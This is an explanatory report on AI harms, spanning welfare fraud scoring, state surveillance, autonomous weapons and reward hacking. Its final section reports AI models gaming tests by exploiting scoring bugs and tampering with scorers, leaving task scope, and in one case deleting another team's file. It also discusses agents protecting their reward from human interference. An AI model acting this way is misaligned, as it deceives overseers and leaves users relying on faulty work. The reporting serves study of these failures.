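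Only some of these systems used machine learning.

| System | How it produced a score or debt | What usually came next |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare model | Machine learning | Suspended payments and a manual check |
| SyRI | Points and a cut-off, by the government's account | A report to the agencies involved |
| Robodebt | Averaging a year's income | A debt notice |
| MiDAS | Programmed rules | A fraud finding and a fine |

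The entry for MiDAS is based on the plaintiffs' description in a federal lawsuit, Cahoo v. SAS. They said the system used "logic trees" and spread income evenly over a quarter, which is similar to Robodebt's averaging. SyRI is harder to classify because the government called it a simple decision tree but kept the model secret, so the court could not check. The judges accepted that the government was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it.

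Robodebt was by far the largest of the four, and its calculations were simple enough to do in a spreadsheet, so a ban on machine learning in welfare would not have covered it. APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, notes in an overview of the Royal Commission's report that the scheme gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act. Officials could have found both faults by checking the calculations by hand against the law.

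In the Dutch case, the learning model probably had more influence on which families were harmed than on how badly they were harmed. Amnesty International, which wrote its report about the model, calls it a small but important part of the scandal. The parliamentary inquiry spreads the blame across the cabinet, parliament, the courts, budget cuts and the press. Counting the whole scandal as harm caused by AI therefore overstates AI's share. Leaving automation out would also be wrong, because a caseworker writing each accusation by hand could hardly have produced hundreds of thousands of them, and might have noticed after the first few dozen that the sums made no sense.

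### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew this history when it began designing a welfare model, Smart Check, in 2019. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find a larger share of faulty applications and save €2.4 million a year. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. Its developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, trained it on 3,400 past investigations and consulted outside experts. A council of benefit recipients and advocates opposed it anyway, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

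The first version wrongly flagged people from non-Western countries almost twice as often as Westerners. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives enough data to show why "fair" was so hard to define. Take 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
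| Chance that a flag is wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Chance that a blameless applicant gets a flag | 26% | 44% |

The model looks biased against foreigners because blameless non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to face an investigation than blameless Dutch ones. It also looks biased against the Dutch, since a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be mistaken. Both readings are correct. They differ because people had labelled a larger share of non-Dutch applications in the data as worth investigating, about 60% compared with 47%. When groups differ in this way, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The people who assigned the labels could also be biased, so the 60% may reflect their judgment rather than anything about the applicants.

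The city decided to equalise the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged. To do this, it changed how much each past application counted in training. Among faulty applications, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. It did the opposite for applications that had nothing wrong with them. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to close, widened.

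The city then ran a live pilot in the summer of 2023 on nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. Bias also returned, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023.

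The failure was partly due to a mismatch in base rates. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold score of 0.56 was too low for real applicants and that raising it could easily have reduced the excess flags. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of it may be due to chance, since the pilot was small and only a fraction of the applicants were flagged.

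Amsterdam then went back to using caseworkers, who also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants, but unlike the governments behind the national schemes, it stopped before the model had done much damage.

### Scoring that works as intended

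In the control pathway, by contrast, accurate scores cause the harm. China is the usual example. It has no national score that ranks every citizen, although popular accounts often describe one. "Social credit" is a loose collection of measures by different agencies, and much of it concerns whether companies obey regulations. Its harshest measure for individuals is a court blacklist of people who fail to comply with judgments, usually by not paying a debt. People on it cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets, among other restrictions. Some towns, such as Rongcheng on the east coast, have tried points schemes for residents, mostly with modest rewards. Sesame Credit, which foreign reports often mistook for a government score, is a private company's product.

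The blacklist can still do serious harm. A salesman banned from fast trains may lose his job and find his debt harder to pay, and an official with a grudge could misuse a list. But most of this is record-keeping that involves little AI. The European Union now bans some social scoring, but a law aimed at a single comprehensive score could fail to cover these lists.

Xinjiang, the home of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, is a far more severe case. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flags people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's mobile app in 2019 and found that grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity, avoiding neighbours and enthusiastically collecting money for a mosque. Many of the rules were simple, such as flagging anyone who drove a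 car registered to somebody else. According to the China Cables, government documents that journalists published in 2019, the platform produced 24,412 names in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of those people to "education and training", meaning the internment camps, and put 706 in criminal detention.

The first four of the five steps are present, but the last is missing because a detainee has no real appeal. Better data or a higher threshold would spare some people the authorities did not mean to detain. But a man whom the platform correctly identifies as devout loses his freedom because the system is working as intended. Balancing error rates between groups makes no sense when the purpose is to single out one group. Remedies have to limit what the state may collect and do, or what foreign firms may sell to it. Weighing such losses of freedom against deaths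 is a separate measurement problem.

### Whether the tools keep regimes in power

If AI helps an authoritarian government survive, it harms everyone who has to keep living under that government, not only the people the government detains. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) looked for evidence of this in Chinese police purchases of facial recognition. Facial recognition is used for surveillance rather than scoring, but it serves the same kind of control.

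Beraja and colleagues first found that local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. Places with a lot of police AI may therefore have had more protests to begin with, so a simple comparison could make the technology look as if it caused them. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the weather, which affects how likely protests are but is outside police control. They checked whether the same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more AI.

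An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely values are spread) in a police force's past AI purchases cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by about half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by other local agencies. This makes it less likely that the result comes from local governments being well run or keen on technology.

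The study is good evidence that the tools suppress protest, but weaker evidence that they keep a regime in power, since a government can survive many protests or fall after only a few. The basic estimate has a fairly wide margin of error. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI yet.

The other finding may matter more outside China. Within two years of winning a police contract that followed local unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, including commercial ones, and became roughly three times as likely to start exporting. In effect, government spending on repression at home paid for products that other governments could buy.

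### The case for scoring

Supporters of scoring make the serious argument that fraud and error are expensive and that the older ways of finding them were unpleasant too. In the SyRI case, the Dutch government put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and nobody disputed the figures. The judges accepted that fighting fraud justified some intrusion, but they struck down the SyRI law because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked.

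Michigan later had the opposite problem to MiDAS. The pandemic overwhelmed its unemployment agency, and a state audit found that at least $3.9 billion of the $39 billion it paid out was improper, according to Bridge Michigan. That figure includes official mistakes as well as fraud. Without some way of choosing whom to check, an agency must check everyone or nobody. Until 2007 Amsterdam's policy was to visit the home of every welfare applicant, and a good model could have spared most of them the visit.

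The second argument for automated scoring is that a program treats identical applications identically, while two caseworkers may treat the same application differently. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than the officials it replaces, given that nobody in Amsterdam had tried systematically to correct the officials' bias. But a program applies a bad rule just as consistently as a good one, and Robodebt applied one bad calculation to hundreds of thousands of people. The one advantage was that the government could identify every debt based on averaging and reduce them all to zero in a single decision, which would have been impossible with 400,000 individual misjudgements.

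The weakest part of the case for scoring people is fraud detection, because agencies rarely show that their models beat the alternative. Amsterdam tested its model and found that it did not. In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority examined the tax office's algorithms and found that about half lacked proper justification, according to Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025). Bits of Freedom campaigns against such systems, and the tax office replies that the regulator only questioned whether the algorithms were lawful. Still, an agency that has spent years choosing whom to audit should be able to say whether its method works.

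Scoring is easiest to defend when a wrong flag does little harm. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, suggested that the city build a model to find people who qualify for welfare but have never applied. That model would also make mistakes, and some people would get a letter about welfare they don't qualify for.

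## How autonomous weapons harm people

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A soldier may still be able to turn it off, but sensors and software determine what it hits and when. There is much less evidence of harm from these weapons than from government scoring. Armies have little reason to publish their failures, and investigators can rarely tell from a wrecked drone whether a person was steering it.

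### What counts as an autonomous weapon

People often confuse autonomous weapons with remotely piloted drones and decision-support systems. The pilot of a remotely piloted drone watches the video, picks the target and attacks it. A decision-support system proposes targets, and a person decides whether to attack them.

The definition above is close to the one the US Defense Department uses. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls it the "standard view" because many governments, scholars and campaigners share it. The definition doesn't require AI, so it covers landmines. It also covers the Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1980s that can circle for up to nine hours and dives onto any air-defence radar it detects. Narrower definitions can make it too easy for a government to say it has no autonomous weapons. Britain's defence ministry could say this when it once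 reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction".

A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person can turn it off. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in an area. A commander can turn the gun off, but it picks its own targets while it is on.

It is harder to say whether a person or software chose the target of the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Many earlier drones in Ukraine used AI only for the "last mile", after a pilot had chosen the target. In Zaporizhzhia, operators apparently chose a petrol station and the drone then chose something to hit there, probably a propane tank. It is more useful to count the tank as the target, and so to say that software selected it, because the choice of tank determined who was standing nearby when the drone struck.

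| System | What selects the specific target | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted drone | The pilot | No |
| "Last mile" drone | The pilot, before software takes over the steering | No |
| Decision-support system | A person, from the software's suggestions | No |
| Zaporizhzhia drone | Apparently software, within a place people chose | Yes, on most readings |
| Harpy | The weapon's radar detector | Yes |
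| Landmine | A mechanism that the victim sets off | Yes, under the standard view |

### The evidence from Libya and Zaporizhzhia

In 2021 the UN's expert panel on Libya described an offensive, begun in March 2020, in which forces allied with the UN-backed government drove back the troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. In a passage reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel wrote that armed drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters, without specifying which. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

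The passage doesn't establish that robots had hunted people on their own for the first time, although several news outlets read it that way. The word "or" leaves open which weapons attacked, and a drone that can work without a connection may still have had a pilot that day. The panel's phrase "significant casualties" seems in context to refer to the air-defence systems of Haftar's troops, though The Verge took it to mean the troops themselves. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer, pointed out that the fighting also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute deaths to any one weapon. The manufacturer had advertised machine learning that could respond to targets including people, but after the UN report it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

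The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is stronger. Kramer (2026) reported the investigation for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian investigators found no antennas on the drones, and Meduza adds that the fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drone carried an Nvidia minicomputer with unencrypted contents, which officials say included terrain images for navigation and code showing which objects the drone had been trained to attack.

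The missing antennas suggest that nobody was steering the drone, but they don't show that software chose the target, because it could also have been flying to preset coordinates. The code is the best evidence of target selection, and the public has only the Ukrainian side's description of it. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs, which shows that the hardware was real but not what it was doing.

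These were probably not the first deaths of this kind. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report about a test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, two years earlier. A Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died. Five people died in the two Ukrainian cases. Landmines have killed many thousands, so any estimate of the harm from autonomous weapons depends heavily on whether it includes landmines.

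### Why attacks can grow with the number of drones

An army with remotely piloted drones can run out of pilots before it runs out of drones. Suppose it has 50 pilots who can each carry out eight attacks a day. It can make at most 400 attacks a day, even if it has 5,000 drones. If the drones find their own targets, the same army could launch all 5,000. It would still need people to transport and launch them, but one crew can launch many drones and doesn't have to guide each one to its target.

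If 2% of attacks hit civilians, an increase from 400 to 5,000 attacks a day would raise the number that hit civilians from 8 to 100 a day, even though the weapon would be no less accurate.

Combat in Ukraine has given armies other reasons to remove the pilot. Kramer reports that pilots have become prime targets. An enemy can also jam or take over the radio link between pilot and drone, and dev.ua notes that a drone without a link avoids this risk. But without the link, the drone's own side can't call it back.

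Coordination among drones could further reduce the need for operators. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes three Ukrainian drones that set the timing of a strike among themselves. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian analysts think Russia's V2U drone selects targets independently and uses visual markings to coordinate with other drones. Both examples involve small groups, and nobody has yet shown that thousands of drones can coordinate this way in combat.

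### Deliberate attacks on civilians

In a deliberate attack on people or objects that the laws of war protect, an autonomous weapon needs no pilot who might refuse to take part or later testify about what the video showed. It also lets a few people carry out many attacks.

The deaths in Zaporizhzhia probably belong in this category. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing its autonomous drones on military recruitment centres and on civilian objects such as petrol pumps and propane tanks. These officials are on one side of the war, and Russia's reasons for choosing the targets are unclear. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore a navigation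 error, but with better navigation the drone would have exploded at the propane tanks.

So far autonomy has added little to this kind of harm. Russian airstrikes have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians, and older technology caused nearly all of those deaths. But autonomous drones could make such attacks cheaper and more frequent.

### Attacks on the wrong target

Autonomous weapons can harm civilians without anyone intending it if their software mistakes them for soldiers. If civilians greatly outnumber fighters, most of the people the software flags can be innocent, as can happen with fraud scores.

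Autonomous weapons can face conditions in the field that differ from those in training. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, explain that developers commonly split one collection of data at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. If all the pictures come from one summer campaign, developers learn little from the test about how the model will perform in snow. A model can also become less accurate without anyone altering it, for example if an army changes its uniforms during a war.

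The best real figures on accuracy come from Project Maven, a US military programme that uses AI to find people and vehicles in drone footage and other data. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports that the programme's first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. It summarises an article in The Intercept that cites Katrina Manson's book on the project. Those models date from about 2017 and current ones are probably much better, but the figures show how badly a model can perform in places unlike those it was trained on.

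An enemy will also try to fool the software. Troops facing the Harpy often switch off their radars so it can't home in on them. They could also leave a decoy transmitter running somewhere else, and if they put it beside a clinic, the weapon would attack the clinic while working as designed. There are more ways to fool camera-based systems. The drone-warfare researcher Zachary Kallenborn cites a study in which changing a single pixel made a vision system produce a completely different result. An enemy could use paint, netting or stolen uniforms to change what a drone's camera sees, though it can't edit the pixels directly.

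Errors can also repeat across every copy of a system. If each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target on any given day, they will make about ten mistakes a day, for many different reasons. A thousand drones running identical software could have the same average but make no mistakes for 99 days. On the hundredth, local farmers start using a type of tractor that the software misidentifies as a rocket launcher, and all 1,000 drones attack tractors. Sending a second drone to check the first one's target wouldn't help, because it would make the same mistake. One advantage of identical software is that a single update can correct every drone that hasn't yet taken off.

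No one knows how often any of this happens. Colijn and Podar illustrate the dangers with invented scenarios, and Kallenborn says it is an open question how often such errors occur in real use.

### Escalation between opposing systems

Suppose two hostile countries guard a border with autonomous air defences. A surveillance drone from the first country strays across, and the second country's system shoots it down. The first country's system detects the launch, classifies it as an attack and fires at the launcher. Neighbouring batteries then fire too. People may die before either government learns of the fighting.

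Human crews can also start a war by accident, and frightened crews may be more inclined to fire than software. But people usually take longer to act, which gives someone time to telephone the other side. They may also hold fire because an enemy attack would make no sense in the circumstances, such as when a single aircraft appears during peace talks. Software can take such circumstances into account only if its designers thought of them.

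There is little direct evidence for this pathway. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned in 2021 that autonomous weapons increase the risk of escalation, and Colijn and Podar imagine a system that disregards an order to withdraw, but neither gives a real case. Systems such as Israel's Iron Dome already react faster than their human supervisors can. But they mostly shoot at incoming rockets, so their record is little evidence of what happens when two such systems face each other.

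Replacing soldiers with machines could also calm a crisis. After Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing people would have been disproportionate. That decision would have been much harder if a pilot had died.

### Spread to armed groups

The ICRC expects autonomous weapons to reach armed groups and criminal organisations, as it explains in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*. Such groups could get them from a friendly government, capture them or build them from commercial parts.

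Libya illustrates the first two routes. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) listed the Kargu-2 among weapons that Turkey had supplied in breach of an arms embargo. In May 2020, fighters allied with the government captured a Russian-made Pantsir air-defence system, which ended up with an armed group in Zuwarah. After negotiations, it was moved to an airport in Tripoli under Turkish protection so that nobody would fire it by accident. An autonomous drone would be far easier to carry away than a Pantsir.

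Parts are even harder to control. Nvidia sells the computer used in the Zaporizhzhia drones to students and start-ups for a few hundred dollars. It doesn't sell the computer in Russia, but resellers do. According to The Insider, Ukrainian intelligence found the same model in a Russian cruise missile, with markings showing it was made in March 2025, long after Western export restrictions began. The software may spread just as easily. *Warfare* notes that the vision systems in self-driving cars and in weapons rely on very similar technology.

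None of these examples involves an armed group using an autonomous weapon. A militia with the same computer as Russia would still have to train a model, build a drone and test it, without Russia's army, factories and engineers. This will become easier if somebody publishes or sells working targeting software. But a militia may not need such software to attack a crowd, because it can already do so with an ordinary piloted drone.

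### Wars with fewer soldiers at risk

A government deciding whether to go to war has to consider how many of its own soldiers may die. If machines replace those soldiers, the government may accept a war it would once have rejected, and people in the country it attacks suffer the consequences. Drones had already removed people from the battlefield when Christof Heyns, then a UN human rights expert, warned in 2013 that autonomous weapons would also detach them from the decision to kill.

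The nearest real example is the American air war in Somalia, which puts few Americans in danger. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* that the US carried out a record 124 strikes there in 2025, after President Trump loosened the rules, and that American media paid almost no attention. The strikes would very likely have received more coverage if American soldiers had been dying.

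Low risk to its own soldiers doesn't necessarily lead a government to attack. Common Dreams reports 63 strikes in 2019, under Trump, and only 51 in all four years of Joe Biden's presidency, although the US had armed drones throughout. Remotely piloted drones had already removed most of the danger to American troops, so autonomy would change less for the US than for a country that has few trained pilots or faces an enemy skilled at jamming. Keeping soldiers alive is also a benefit, and a country defending itself against invasion has a good reason to send machines in their place.

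### Somalia and AI that helps choose targets

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis by the British civilian-harm monitor Airwars, examines what happened after Project Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning that people still decide whether to attack. The analysis also describes its use in a 2019 raid in Syria, where Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of harm.

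Airwars compared Somalia in the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

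Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That is 35 more than before, out of a total increase of 54. The other 19 deaths came from strikes becoming deadlier on average.

The comparison can't show that Maven caused either change. Shortly before it arrived, Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, but the government loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Each of these policy changes could have raised the death toll without AI. The low number of strikes under Biden, when the US was still using Maven, also suggests that policy matters more than software. A better study would compare strikes with and without Maven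 under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

The counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the record-keeping changed partway through the second period, which could affect the totals. The same page estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, yet the minimum figures in the new analysis add up to 104 in only four years. This is likely because the page counts only strikes that the US declared or probably carried out, while the analysis includes all alleged strikes. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command maintained in early 2020 that more than a decade of operations had caused only two civilian casualties.

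The analysis is more useful for checking the claim that AI targeting protects civilians. Deaths per strike rose, though they might have fallen if Maven had made strikes much safer. Looser rules could have hidden a modest improvement, but those who say the technology saves lives have produced no comparison of their own.

### The argument that autonomous weapons could spare civilians

Supporters argue that autonomous weapons could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Heyns reported the view that if machines could follow the laws of war better than people, armies might even have a duty to use them. The argument rests on three premises:

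1. Machines can distinguish civilians from lawful targets reliably in real combat.
2. They would replace soldiers or weapons that do this worse.
3. Armies would use the improvement to protect civilians.

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they could identify lawful targets better than soldiers do, because software can search an image faster than a person and doesn't get tired. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed adding an "ethical governor", a part of the system meant to keep its attacks within the law. Critics reply that a weapon can strike precisely and still hit the wrong target, as when a drone flies through the intended window and kills a civilian family. Whether a person is a lawful target may depend on whether he is surrendering, wounded or carrying a rifle only to guard his goats, which is much harder to recognise than a tank. Machines may improve at this, but armies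 have published no field tests showing that they already match soldiers.

The second premise is stronger. Soldiers can be frightened, exhausted or vengeful, and they sometimes cover for comrades who do wrong. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of US soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent combatant (presumably meaning a non-combatant). Artillery shells can't distinguish civilians from combatants, which is why some experts told Kramer that weapons should be required to carry AI. The benefit, however, depends on what the machine replaces. A drone that checks for civilians before it dives is better than an unguided shell, but it may be no better than a drone whose pilot is already watching the street and can break off the attack.

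The third premise is the weakest. If a new weapon halves the number of civilians killed per attack but the army attacks three times as often, civilian deaths rise by half. Maven's goals included finding more targets and speeding up attacks, and an army that trusts its weapons may also use them in crowded places it once avoided. A commander who wants to kill civilians will also use a precise weapon to do so. The ICRC says that the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have brought widespread devastation for civilians, despite similar promises about precision. Supporters can answer that more attacks might end a war sooner, or that those wars would have been worse with older weapons. Either could be true, but supporters would need evidence from actual wars to show it.

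The argument works best for weapons that attack only distinctive military equipment in places without civilians. In 2021 the ICRC said that most existing autonomous weapons were used in roughly this way, and under close human supervision. Kallenborn points out that a weapon that homes in on powerful radar signals is unlikely to mistake a child for its target, because children don't emit such signals.

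## How reward hacking and wireheading could harm people

Researchers know far more about how reward hacking happens than about how autonomous weapons fail, because they can give a model the same task hundreds of times and count how often it cheats. But hardly any of this evidence involves people being injured. Some evidence shows models doing faulty work in everyday use, and some shows cheating that leads to worse behavior. The case for the extreme danger, that an agent would protect its reward from human interference, is mostly theoretical.

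### A racing boat and a cleaning robot

In one racing video game, a program learned to steer its boat in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The power-ups earned points, which were a proxy for racing well.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. J_proxy(π) is the total proxy reward that the policy earns on average, and J_true(π) is the average total of what the designers really care about. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

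J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the score and makes the real result worse.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point but may reward the robot for only some of them.

| Rooms cleaned | Score if only the attic counts | Score if attic and bedroom count | True value |
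|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Attic and bedroom | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable. A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic raises its score from 0 to 1, while the true value falls from 2 to 1. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no switch raises the score while lowering the true value, as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all.

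Even that proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. On average, its score is 0.5 and the true value is 1.5. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, the score rises to 1 and the true value falls to 1. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when every policy is possible, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

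A hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking, because training may never find the harmful policy. The definition also includes some irrelevant cases. For example, a score for washing dishes counts as hackable because a robot that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would do a great deal of good and still score badly. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

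*Correlated Proxies* (2024) avoids this by comparing the trained system with a baseline policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the baseline, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the baseline. This definition is more useful for measuring harm because it shows whether training left people worse off.

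### Why more optimisation can widen the gap

A coding system might be rewarded for how many of 100 tests its program passes. At first, it raises the score from 60 to 90 by fixing real bugs. The last ten tests are too hard for it to pass this way, but it could reach 100 by exploiting the tests themselves, which would leave the program useless to customers. Until it finds that shortcut, the score and the program's value rise together, so the score looks like a trustworthy measure early in training.

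In earlier experiments that Skalse and colleagues describe, the true reward rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. In one set of experiments, researchers deliberately built imperfect proxies, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

A more powerful search also finds rarer loopholes. If one in a million possible programs fools the tests, a search through a hundred programs will almost certainly not find one, but a search through ten million almost certainly will.

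Harder tasks can also lead models to cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Some models that did not cheat on the standard tasks cheated on harder versions, according to Rogero (2026) in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. Rogero wrote this survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

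### How often current models cheat

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's set-up. The models could describe what users wanted and disavowed cheating when asked, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the behaviour. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on a set of AI research tasks but in only 0.7% on a larger set of mostly software tasks, probably because it could see the full scoring code for the research tasks.

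Telling a model not to cheat helped very little. In METR's results for one task, which Rogero reproduces, the cheating rate was 80% with the original instructions. It fell to 70% when METR added a request not to reward hack, but rose to 95% when METR asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from the same company can differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

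Faisal explains that Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using.

In July 2026, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, used a different definition when it tested models on cybersecurity exercises. It counted a run as cheating if the model left the scope of the exercise or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the results. The following rates can't be compared directly because their definitions and tasks differ too much.

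| Test | Tasks | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | AI research tasks, one model | 30.4% |
| METR, 2025 | Mostly software tasks, the same model | 0.7% |
| AISI, 2026 | Cybersecurity exercises | 7.8% to 14.1%, depending on the model |
| Gray Swan, 2026 | Ordinary agent tasks | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model |

AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor it used to look for cheating may miss some cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. Efroni instead builds known loopholes into tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. This makes detection more reliable, but only for those loopholes.

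It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, with one model family as an exception in each, and a third that found the opposite. Developers seem able to reduce cheating. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on its software tasks. By November, the later GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in only 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs, although Gray Swan used different tasks.

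Even a low rate of cheating can produce many cases. If people gave a model a million tasks a day and it cheated on 0.8% of them, it would cheat 8,000 times a day. The rate for one kind of task can also be much higher than the average. A model tested on 25 scenarios would average 0.8% if it cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. A company that used it mainly for that kind of task would face the higher rate.

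### Faulty work that people rely on

Suppose a hospital asks a coding agent to repair a program that calculates drug doses. The agent gets the program through its tests without fixing the fault, a manager sees the passing tests and approves it, and a nurse gives a child the wrong dose. The cheating harms the child only because nobody caught the fault before the dose was given. A pharmacist could have caught it by working out a few doses by hand, because that check doesn't depend on the tests.

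A study of pneumonia scans shows how a similar failure could harm patients. Rogero describes models that learned to recognise which hospital had taken a scan, because some hospitals had higher rates of pneumonia. They performed much worse on unfamiliar scans. Such a model could miss pneumonia in a patient at a hospital that rarely sees it, and the patient could go untreated. The models learned from labelled examples, without reinforcement learning. Some researchers would call this a misleading correlation rather than reward hacking, but the danger to patients is the same.

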